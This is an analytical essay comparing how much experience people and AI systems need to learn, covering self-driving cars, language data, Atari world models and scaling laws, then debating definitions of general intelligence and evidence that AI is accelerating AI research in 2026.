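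## Why people learn to drive from so little practice

A programmer who joined the clinic's project would pick up its oddities within weeks, without first working on thousands of other clinics' websites. Similarly, a teenager needs only about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, while a driverless car draws on millions of hours. Many people conclude that machine learning methods must lack something basic.

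Sample efficiency measures how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If a person reaches that level after 20 hours and a machine after 20,000, the person is 1,000 times as sample-efficient. The ratio depends heavily on which level of skill we choose and whether we count experience from the first lesson or from birth.

### How large the gap in driving is

Patel makes the argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). He gives no source for the 20 hours, but the exact figure hardly matters. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles with no human driver. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is 10 million hours, or 500,000 times the teenager's practice. Even if she needed 100 hours, the cars would have driven 100,000 times as long as she did.

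Patel accepts that a teenager has also been learning about the physical world since birth. Sixteen years of 14 waking hours a day come to about 82,000 hours. Even if we count all of them, he writes, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Waymo's road miles don't support this, because they amount to 10 million hours, only about 120 times as many. A ratio of 1,000 would take 1.6 billion miles, and a ratio of 10,000 would take 16 billion. Waymo also trains its cars on billions of simulated miles, so Patel may be right, but only if simulated miles count as experience.

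It isn't obvious that simulated miles should count as driving experience. Waymo's simulator learned from real driving, so a simulated mile adds practice but little new information about the world. A teenager who mentally replays a near miss is doing something similar, and nobody adds that to her 20 hours of practice. But leaving out simulation would hide most of the training that this way of learning requires.

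The road miles are also a poor measure of how much practice the model needed, since cars that could already drive covered all 200 million of them. It would be better to count only the miles before Waymo's model first drove as well as a new human driver, but nobody outside the company can say when that was. NVIDIA's small steering network learned to follow a lane most of the time from only 72 hours of examples, less than the combined practice of four teenagers. This suggests that the easy part of driving takes little data and that most of the remaining data goes toward learning to handle rare situations.

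Self-driving cars also have to meet a higher standard than new drivers. New drivers are allowed on the road even though they crash far more often than experienced ones, while Waymo's cars have 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than average drivers. Self-driving cars need some of their extra data to reach that higher standard. A teenager is still ahead in other ways, since she probably knows what a row of cones across a lane means.

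### Counting words and sights

For language, Patel assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is 50,000 times the person's total at 10 trillion tokens, and a million times at 200 trillion.

These ratios leave out everything a child sees and touches. Patel thinks that including it would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would cut the gap to a factor of 100 to 10,000 for a model trained on 10 to 100 trillion. Counting in bits reverses the gap. The human retina sends the brain an estimated 10 million bits a second, so a 12-year-old who has been awake for 200 million seconds has received about 2,000 trillion bits. That is about twelve times as much data as a model gets from 40 trillion tokens, which hold 160 trillion bits at roughly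 4 bits of information each.

Much of what reaches the eye is repetitive, so the second count is surely biased in the machine's favor. But there is no agreed way to convert seconds of sight into tokens of text. Estimates range from a 12-fold lead for one side to a 10,000-fold lead for the other, which is too wide a range to support a precise claim about either.

### What a learner already knows

Defenders of current methods reply that the teenager has already spent 16 years learning to see, move and guess what other people will do, and that she spends her 20 hours of practice adapting these skills to a car. A neural network that starts from random parameters has to learn all of this at once.

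Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, fetches a key and opens a door. Players received no instructions. The researchers changed the graphics or controls to take away one kind of prior knowledge at a time, but kept the layout and goal the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

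| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background texture that hides where one can stand or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins that kill | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured background, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
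| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everybody fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. In the hardest version, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay.

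This is good evidence that people depend on what they already know, but it doesn't show that prior knowledge explains the whole gap between people and machines. Hiding every visual cue made people about 11 times slower, and the gap was much larger than that. On a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and a learning program needed about 4 million. After the researchers changed the graphics, people needed 6,500 and the program still needed about 4 million, so people were still about 600 times as efficient.

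Even in the hardest version, though, players knew that things fall down and that the left key moves the character left. They could also already see, and had a lifetime of experience navigating. The remaining factor of 600 might come from knowledge that the experiment didn't remove or from a better way of learning, and the results don't show how much each contributes.

### Two hours of Atari

We can also ask how well a machine does when its designers try to save data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe a program that starts with no knowledge of a game and learns a world model, a network that predicts how the game will change in response to each action. It works roughly as follows:

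1. One network turns the screen into a compact description of the situation.
2. A second predicts the next situation and the points gained for any action the program might take.
3. Before acting, the program samples several actions, imagines where each would lead and puts more effort into the promising ones.
4. Training makes the program favour the actions that this search recommends, and corrects the world model whenever its prediction differs from what happened.
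5. The program goes back over old experience with its improved model and draws new lessons from it.

On a standard test, the program gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games, or about two hours of play. The test scales results so that random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1:

scaled score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

EfficientZero V2 had a median of 1.29 and an average of 2.43, and it beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. A few very large wins raise the average. In Asterix, for example, the program scored about 62,000 points and the human about 8,500. But in Private Eye, where a detective has to search a large area and points are rare, the program scored 100 and the human about 70,000.

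So a network that starts with no prior knowledge can learn some tasks about as fast as people do, which counts against the idea that neural networks are inherently thousands of times slower. The program's failures fit the Dubey results. It can learn from points that come quickly, but when points come late, a player needs some idea of what is worth trying, and people already have one when they start playing.

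This method needs less real experience but more computation, because it simulates many actions for every real one. That suits driving, where real mistakes can have serious consequences. Two hours of play are enough to learn a fairly good model of an Atari game, because the game is small and has fixed rules, but nobody has shown that the method works as well for a city street.

### The genome, blindness and a second language

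Patel argues that the human genome is too small to hold the missing training data, which some people say evolution supplied. He gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, but it holds at most about 750 megabytes, because each of its roughly 3 billion letters is one of four and so carries at most 2 bits. A leading model's parameters take up terabytes, so the genome can't contain anything like a trained network, and a child has to learn the details during life.

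But a useful piece of prior knowledge can be very short. Assuming that things that look alike behave alike saved players several minutes in the Dubey game, and a few lines of code can build a similar assumption into a network. Patel himself thinks that evolution found good settings and goals for learning. If he is right, the genome argument supports the view that machines lack something basic, because the critics say machines lack better rules for learning.

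Patel also points out that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. He adds that a deaf person who takes in language only through signing and reading receives far fewer than 200 million words. These are strong arguments against the idea that large amounts of sensory data explain human language or reasoning. They are much weaker for driving, because a blind person can't learn to drive safely and 16 years of sight are directly relevant experience.

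His best argument is about learning after the basics. An educated adult doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. A trained language model has also learned the basics, yet developers still collect examples from hundreds of experts for each new skill, then have the model attempt each practice problem hundreds or thousands of times, where a student might try it once or twice. Both learners start with a great deal of knowledge here, so the objection that their starting points are unequal is much weaker.

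A model often learns an unfamiliar code library from documentation in its prompt as fast as any programmer, but that knowledge doesn't last. Models are slow to make new skills permanent, while people seem to do it from few examples.

### Raising a machine first and teaching it to drive later

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, accepts that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving lessons with all of Waymo's data, but he says machines also do badly in a fair comparison. No known general learning algorithm would become a competent driver after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by 30 hours in a real car with a little instruction. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it by now, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

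Waymo's vision-language model is a small step in this direction because it had general training before it was trained on driving data, though it can't drive a car by itself. If the general training helps in unusual scenes, as Waymo says, then general experience carries over to driving, as the defenders expect.

One possible answer to Byrnes is that the right network would be too big for a car. Tesla's current in-car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters of 4 bits each. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, which is about 3,000 times as many. This limits what a company can sell, but it doesn't explain why nobody has demonstrated such a network in a data centre. One defender of current methods thought a greatly enlarged relative of EfficientZero V2 would probably learn to drive as well as a person if given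 about two years of varied driving. If the driving were non-stop, that would be 17,500 hours, almost 600 times what Byrnes asks for.

His objection therefore still holds, but it shows only that something is missing, not how large the missing piece is. That piece might be a new principle or a way of combining a world model with the broad knowledge language models already have.

### Would a larger network be enough?

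Larger networks need less data to reach the same level of performance. The brain is larger than any artificial network, which should help people learn from less practice. Patel estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters, so if one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is about 20 times as large.

In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their prediction error:

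L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain if both were unlimited. The second term is the error added by having a small network, and the third is the error added by having limited data. The fitted exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training takes computation in proportion to N × D. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and chooses N and D to make L as small as possible. At the best choice, shifting a little of the budget from data to size makes no difference, which requires

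α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is then 0.28/0.34 = 0.82 times the data term, and the two add up to 1.82 data terms. Now let the network grow without limit. The size term disappears, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value before the error exceeds what it was. Because the data term is proportional to 1/D^0.28, the developer can reduce the data by a factor of

1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

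A network 20 times as large would need about 4.5 times less data, and an infinitely large one only 8.5 times less. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla results in 2024, and their constants give a limit of about 7 times. Patel, who rounds the limit to 10, concludes that size can't account for a gap of thousands or millions of times and that people must follow a different scaling curve.

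His calculation assumes that developers balance size and data as the formula recommends, but they don't. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, note that leading models train on up to 100 times more data than the formula recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. In such a model, the size term is about three times the data term, so a network of unlimited size would need about 140 times less data, rather than 8.5 times less. But if the gap in words is at least 50,000-fold, people would still be more than 350 times as efficient.

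The formula is also a weak way to compare people with models because it gives the data needed to reach the same prediction error, and language models already predict the next token better than people do. A person who has read 200 million words predicts worse than a leading model but still understands a great deal. The calculation shows that larger networks trained in the same way won't learn from as little text as people do, but it can't be used to estimate how much data a machine would need to understand as much as a person while predicting worse.

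### Did training become more efficient in 2026?

The Chinchilla constants describe the training methods of 2022, and better methods could change them. If a new method halved B, a developer could reach the same error with about a twelfth of the data, since 2^(1/0.28) ≈ 12.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the prediction error of 13 of the company's base models, going back to GPT-3.5. Base models have learned to predict text but have not yet had reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested them all on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training.

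In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A drop of 0.156 raises the probability that a model typically gives to the correct token by about 17 percent. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

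The acceleration shows that training to predict text is still improving, but it doesn't show that models learn more from each example. The chart plots error against date, and a lower error could mean that OpenAI used more data, a larger network or a better method. Only a better method would change the argument about sample efficiency. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like the same chart plotted against training computation. A chart of error against the amount of training data would be even more useful for our question.

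The steep line may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. The pseudonymous gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of delayed research and unused computing power took effect together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on the chart, followed by a large fall. If gw is right, the line is steep partly because OpenAI was catching up, and it may flatten again. Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurement, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens along the way and the test set is small.

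Broader tests of ability show no matching jump. This may be because they also reflect reinforcement learning, which this measure leaves out, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

The most direct evidence on where the gains come from is an older, smaller-scale study by Patel and Han. They trained small models using different combinations of the published training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. They measured computation, not the number of examples, and they warn that data quality may matter less for large models. If the pattern holds, most of the progress came from better data rather than better models, and nothing in OpenAI's data contradicts that.

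### When inefficiency matters

A company has to train a model only once. If training costs T, each use costs c and there are n uses, then

cost per use = T/n + c

and the first part shrinks as n grows. Patel compares this with a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before she could program. She would be near retirement before she was any use, and could then work on only one project at a time. A model can do that reading in months and use it in billions of sessions.

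A large enough fleet can make up for very inefficient learning, at least for anything that one car can learn on behalf of the others. Waymo's cars have driven 10 million hours, which is about 2,200 hours for each of the roughly 4,500 cars in its fleet. Spread over 500,000 cars, the same total would be 20 hours each, the same as a teenager needs.

Learned models can't get enough training examples of things that happen too rarely or change too quickly. Waymo revised its software twice after its cars drove into closed freeway lanes, and in November the cars did it again. Only one receptionist at the clinic squeezes in feverish children, and she will explain the practice only once. Patel thinks much of software engineering is like this, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now. AI companies hope to automate AI research first and have the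 automated researchers find a more efficient way of learning. Those researchers would have to find it while still learning inefficiently themselves.

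## Whether success at these tasks is a step toward general intelligence

That plan could work even if today's models can't themselves be developed into general intelligence, since a program can help people build something very different from itself. Whether the models would then count as a step toward general intelligence depends on how we define "step" and "general intelligence".

### Three definitions

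By the simplest definition, a generally intelligent system does many kinds of intellectual work well, but it is hard to decide how many kinds and how well. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* commentary, requires roughly the range that an individual person has. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a much higher bar that no human could meet, which is to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

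Leading language models have about the breadth that the commentary asks for, but they fall well short of the institute's standard. Epoch AI found in November that no model did any of Epoch's own tasks to the standard it expects of an employee, and GPT-6.2 completed only about 16 percent of a set of realistic legal tasks. A driverless car doesn't qualify under either version because it only drives.

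Another approach compares a machine's abilities with a person's, one by one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistics on human ability tests. It makes each ability worth ten points and tests two OpenAI models.

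| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storing new memories, which includes remembering a rule that a colleague explained a week earlier. The total scores are out of date, since GPT-5 is much weaker than the models of late 2026. But the two models scored zero on memory because their parameters don't change while people use them, and this is also true of newer models.

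The equal weights are open to question. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system with 90 percent for speed and nothing for memory still earns nine points from the pair, and doubts that we should call such a system generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that averaging lets a very strong ability hide a missing one. A system that was perfect at everything except storing memories would score 90 percent. If we instead multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, this system would score zero, but so would GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the measure would no longer show the progress between them. However, Hendrycks and colleagues count only a score of 100 percent as AGI, so their average can make a system without memory look closer to AGI than it is, but can't make it qualify.

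François Chollet, an AI researcher formerly at Google, rejects skill as the measure altogether. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that a developer can buy any amount of skill at a task with enough data or enough built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, it is an average over many tasks of

difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

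Chollet's measure has the same difficulty as the comparison with the teenage driver, because somebody has to decide how much a learner already knew. Suppose two programmers reach the same level on an unfamiliar system, one after 2 units of practice and the other after 90. If we decide that both started with 10 units of relevant knowledge, the first scores about eight times as high (100/12). If we decide that both started with 1,000 units, their scores are almost equal (1,090/1,002).

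Current systems do worst by this definition. Language models learn quickly from examples in a prompt, but they need far more practice than people do to acquire lasting skills, and driverless cars learn from millions of hours of driving. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to measure learning efficiency directly.

### Four meanings of "step"

One technology can be a step toward another by becoming part of it. The networks that interpret Waymo's sensor data might one day help a general-purpose robot see. So far, though, Waymo has borrowed from a more general system instead, by training Google's Gemini to understand roads. Language models are better candidates for becoming part of a general intelligence, since a single network already does many jobs.

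Success at these tasks can also be evidence that an approach works. When Tesla replaced 300,000 lines of hand-written code with a trained network, the result supported the idea that learned models can do the work of rules, whether or not anyone reuses that network. But unless we know why a method has kept improving, we can't infer from the improvement alone that it will continue until the method reaches general intelligence.

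A technology can help build the next one by serving as a tool, as coding agents do when they write the software that trains their successors, or by attracting money and effort. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in November, in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic was planning what could be the biggest stock-market launch ever. Much of what AI companies buy with such sums, including computer chips and the software for coordinating thousands of them, would also be useful for quite different learning methods. But some of it suits only the present kind of network, and generous funding for one approach can draw researchers away from others.

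Someone can therefore believe that a generally intelligent machine will contain no part of a language model and still think that language models will lead to that machine decades sooner.

### Driving as a lower bound

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued on his blog in 2019 that slow progress on driverless cars was a reason to expect human-level AI much later than many of his colleagues did:

1. A machine with human-level general intelligence could drive a car at least as well as a person.
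2. Cars that can drive anywhere at any time without human help are 30 to 50 years away.
3. Therefore human-level general intelligence is at least 30 to 50 years away.

He didn't think that a driverless car needs general intelligence. He called driving a lower bound on it, and "a very low bound".

His second premise came from Chris Urmson, who had led Google's driverless-car project and then ran the start-up Aurora. Urmson had predicted that driverless cars would join ordinary traffic slowly over 30 to 50 years, including the time needed to manufacture and sell them. One of Brooks's readers quoted interviews in which Urmson also expected small deployments within five years. Brooks replied that these would be confined to limited areas and wouldn't count. He was right that they would be confined. Seven years later, Waymo has thousands of cars in 15 metropolitan areas, and no company has a car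 that can drive everywhere.

The second premise also assumes much of the conclusion. If somebody built a general intelligence in 2035, it could presumably learn to drive that year, so anyone who predicts that driving will take until at least 2049 has already assumed that general intelligence won't come sooner. The argument does show that it is inconsistent to expect general intelligence within a few years and full self-driving only decades later, though it doesn't show which of the two dates should change.

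The first premise is also too broad. A blind person can't drive but may be highly intelligent, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave motor skills out of their definition. A machine might also understand a road perfectly but think too slowly to steer. We can avoid these counterexamples by limiting the premise to judgement. For example, a generally intelligent machine that saw a row of cones across a lane would know that the lane was closed.

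Waymo's cars were still getting this wrong in November. But the network in a car is small, so its mistakes don't show what the best language models would do. A fairer test would give a leading model the recorded video and as much time as it needed, then ask whether the car may go on. If it usually answered correctly, the remaining obstacles would be speed and cost. If it didn't, Brooks's argument would apply to language models as well.

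### The reply that driving is narrow

The usual reply is that driving requires little general intelligence, so success at it isn't much evidence of progress toward general intelligence. A driving system controls only steering, acceleration and braking, people mostly agree on what good driving is, and a company can collect millions of hours of data on this one task. A specialised system could therefore master driving, as chess programs mastered chess, and remain useless at everything else.

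This is a good description of ordinary city driving. Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers do, but they can't do unrelated tasks such as booking a clinic appointment. The description is less convincing for cars that must drive anywhere, since they will encounter burning vehicles, floods and police officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo added a model with general knowledge for situations like these. One reader told Brooks that full autonomy would need almost complete general intelligence unless we altered the roads. Brooks was unsure, but he expected cities to adapt their roads first.

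Some sceptics about AI argue that if engineers can't finish even a narrow task like driving, general intelligence must be much further off. Others dismiss the success of driverless cars because driving is a narrow task. Both can be right, because failure at a narrow task is stronger evidence about general intelligence than success is.

To see why, suppose a generally intelligent system has a 95 percent chance of learning to drive anywhere, and a specialised system has a 60 percent chance. As with Waymo's maps, we multiply the starting odds that a system is generally intelligent by the strength of the evidence. Success raises those odds by a factor of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and failure lowers them by a factor of 0.40/0.05, or 8. If the odds start even, success raises the probability to 61 percent and failure lowers it to 11 percent. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study,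 but failure would still be the stronger evidence if we replaced the 60 percent with any value between 5 and 95 percent.

That calculation applies only to a system that somebody has tried on the task. Nobody had claimed that Waymo's car is generally intelligent, and when it misreads a closed lane, we learn only that this car isn't.

Success at software is stronger evidence of general ability than success at driving, because the same model that builds a clinic's website can also prove theorems and summarise a contract. The evidence is still limited, since developers train these models more heavily on programming than on most other work.

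### Are language models a detour?

Yann LeCun has called language models an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Human-level intelligence requires a world model and the ability to plan with it.
2. Training a network to predict text doesn't give it either of these.
3. Therefore better language models don't bring us closer to human-level intelligence.

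In *On the limits of large language models*, Michael Stal, a software architect at Siemens, gives more detailed reasons for the second premise. He argues that a model's parameters can't adapt to new concepts without retraining, and that information passes through its layers in only one direction, whereas human thought keeps looping back. He adds that models learn correlations from a fixed collection of text, while people learn by acting and seeing what happens.

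The point about fixed parameters holds for the systems of 2026. The other two points apply better to a language model on its own than to an agent. Information flows one way within a single prediction, but a model that writes out its reasoning uses that text as input for what it writes next, so a late conclusion can lead it to revise an early step. Agents also act and read the results, and reinforcement learning adjusts their parameters according to how those actions turn out. This learning happens during training and mostly inside computers, so it is much narrower than a child's experience.

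It is also hard to believe that a model could write a compiler over two weeks without any planning. LeCun could reply that the tests provided much of the guidance, and that software is unusually orderly. The car-wash questions partly support him, because models that can state that a car must be present to be washed still recommend leaving it at home.

Even if LeCun is right about world models, they might end up working alongside language models, as similar components already do in Waymo's cars. His claim is also mainly about which components a generally intelligent system would need. A language model that wrote the code for the kind of system he prefers would be a useful tool for reaching general intelligence, even if it were not part of that system.

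Other critics argue that language models have made no progress on any of the basic research problems they list. One such list has six: planning for tasks that contain other tasks, continual learning, learning from video, learning from little data, coping with new situations, and reliability.

None of these problems is solved, but there has been some progress. Agents now divide large software projects into smaller jobs and finish many of them, which requires some planning at more than one level. Learned models have also produced new proofs, which is evidence that they can cope with new problems, at least in mathematics. Agents' time horizons on METR's tasks have grown quickly, which required individual steps to become more reliable.

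The critics have stronger arguments about continual learning and learning from little data. Video is difficult because there are far too many possible next frames to list, whereas a model can give a probability to each possible next token of text. A single pixel also means almost nothing. Waymo's simulator generates realistic camera images, so learned models can clearly capture something about how a scene looks and changes, but language models contributed little to this.

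Whether all six problems are obstacles to general intelligence depends on how the term is defined. If it means breadth of performance, a system could have general intelligence and still learn very inefficiently. Under Chollet's definition, a system that learns inefficiently does not have general intelligence.

### Has general intelligence already arrived?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues think the destination is already behind us. According to the university's own account by Erika Johnson, the four researchers, from philosophy, linguistics and computer science, reason as follows:

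1. General intelligence means enough breadth and depth of ability, and individual people set the standard for "enough".
2. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like mechanism or a body.
3. Current language models have the breadth and depth of individual people.
4. Therefore they have general intelligence.

For the third premise, the commentary ranks evidence in tiers, much as we might judge a stranger. The lowest tier is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the real people. The next tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. Very few people reach the highest tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, and the commentary didn't claim that models had. Some of the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which came after the commentary,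 arguably belong in that tier.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that the argument is circular. Engineers design language models to produce text that resembles the work of a thinking person, so the resemblance can't serve as evidence of thought. This is a strong objection to the conversation test but a much weaker one for software, because sounding human doesn't make a faulty program run. Salvaggio accepts this, writing that "Code runs or doesn't run" and that a machine which behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. His objection is aimed at tasks such as consoling a lonely person, where the words matter because of who says them.

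He also disagrees with the commentary about what intelligence is, not just how to test for it. He describes it as an inner state that lets someone doubt and weigh evidence. By that definition, no record of performance, however long, could settle whether a system is intelligent.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, makes a more testable objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which argues that success on benchmarks doesn't entail general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues can reply that we judge people by their results too. But when a person wins a mathematics medal, we can safely assume they know to take the car when they go to the car wash. As Mitchell argued, we can't make such inferences about these models, so the same results are weaker evidence of general ability when they come from a machine.

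*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several families of definition and concludes that the systems in the 2025 study fail if the standard is a well-educated adult, because they lack an adult's full range of abilities. Defenders of the commentary could point out that some people can't form new memories after a brain injury, and we still call them intelligent. That is a good argument for applying the word "intelligent" to the models, but the clinic would still hesitate to hire a receptionist who forgot every conversation overnight.

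*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term many people use for a machine that could take over most jobs. The commentary makes a reasonable case that language models have a kind of general intelligence, but that case is hardly relevant to whether they could take over most jobs.

### AI that speeds up AI research

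The claim that language models are a tool for building their successors is the easiest to investigate, because AI companies keep records of their own progress. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of its records for 11 weeks. The researchers saw data on computing power and staffing, as well as results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, making as much progress between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous two years. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the change. They tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

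The doubling is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump and otherwise a steady pace. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

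If overall progress has doubled, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's ability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the software uses that power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total rises to four and computing power still contributes one, software's contribution must have tripled to three.

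Software progress in turn depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

software progress ∝ √(research work × experiment computing)

If computing power for experiments stays the same, tripling software progress takes nine times as much research work. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises her guess to about ten because researchers find the easier ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

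Self-reports deserve some suspicion, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers typically estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Other evidence comes from code output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculates that this implies that researchers' output more than doubled, but he assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

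Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR ruled out computing power for training as an explanation, but companies also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, with exponents of 0.55 for research work and 0.45 for experiments. Under this formula, tripling software progress would take about 7.4 times as much research work if computing power for experiments stayed constant, but only three times as much if it also tripled. He argues that a company whose researchers had become faster would have had every reason to expand their experiments, and that in that case AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

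This is a plausible inference from incentives, but it isn't a measurement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power. A few years of such figures would largely settle the question.

By contrast, Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress when it released Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

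The two companies may differ, or their indexes may measure different things. DeepMind's position may also be changing. In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both companies report that AI can write most of a company's code before it can do most of its research. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such contributions.

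Language models are already useful for building better language models, and at Anthropic they have probably sped up the work considerably. It is less clear that this brings general intelligence closer at the same rate. METR's estimate covers tasks that a program or another model can grade. If the missing ability is learning lastingly from a few examples, a company could double its pace on tasks that can be graded this way without getting any nearer to general intelligence. Epoch AI found that models reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, which is a reason to doubt that they will soon discover, without human help, a new way of learning. They could still help a researcher discover one, because she has a better chance if she can test ten of her own ideas in the time it used to take to test one.

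Cotra also considers what would happen if better models sped up the work on still better ones. In that case, an extrapolation she calls naive leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

### What forecasters expect

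The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates for its milestone of AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) in 2047.

The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's study of Anthropic, so its members might give earlier dates now. But the dates are based on the assumption that it happens this century, and including the possibility that it takes longer or never happens would make them later.

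These forecasts don't contradict Chen, Belkin and colleagues, who use a different standard, one person's range of abilities. Brooks's lower bound doesn't apply to the forecasts either, because the milestone excludes physical occupations such as driving a taxi. The milestone covers every other occupation, so the hardest one determines the date. AI could outperform the best people in 95 percent of office jobs by 2035, and the panel could still be right about 2050 if a very good receptionist were still better than any machine at deciding when to fit in a child with a fever.

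## What would count as a breakthrough in learning

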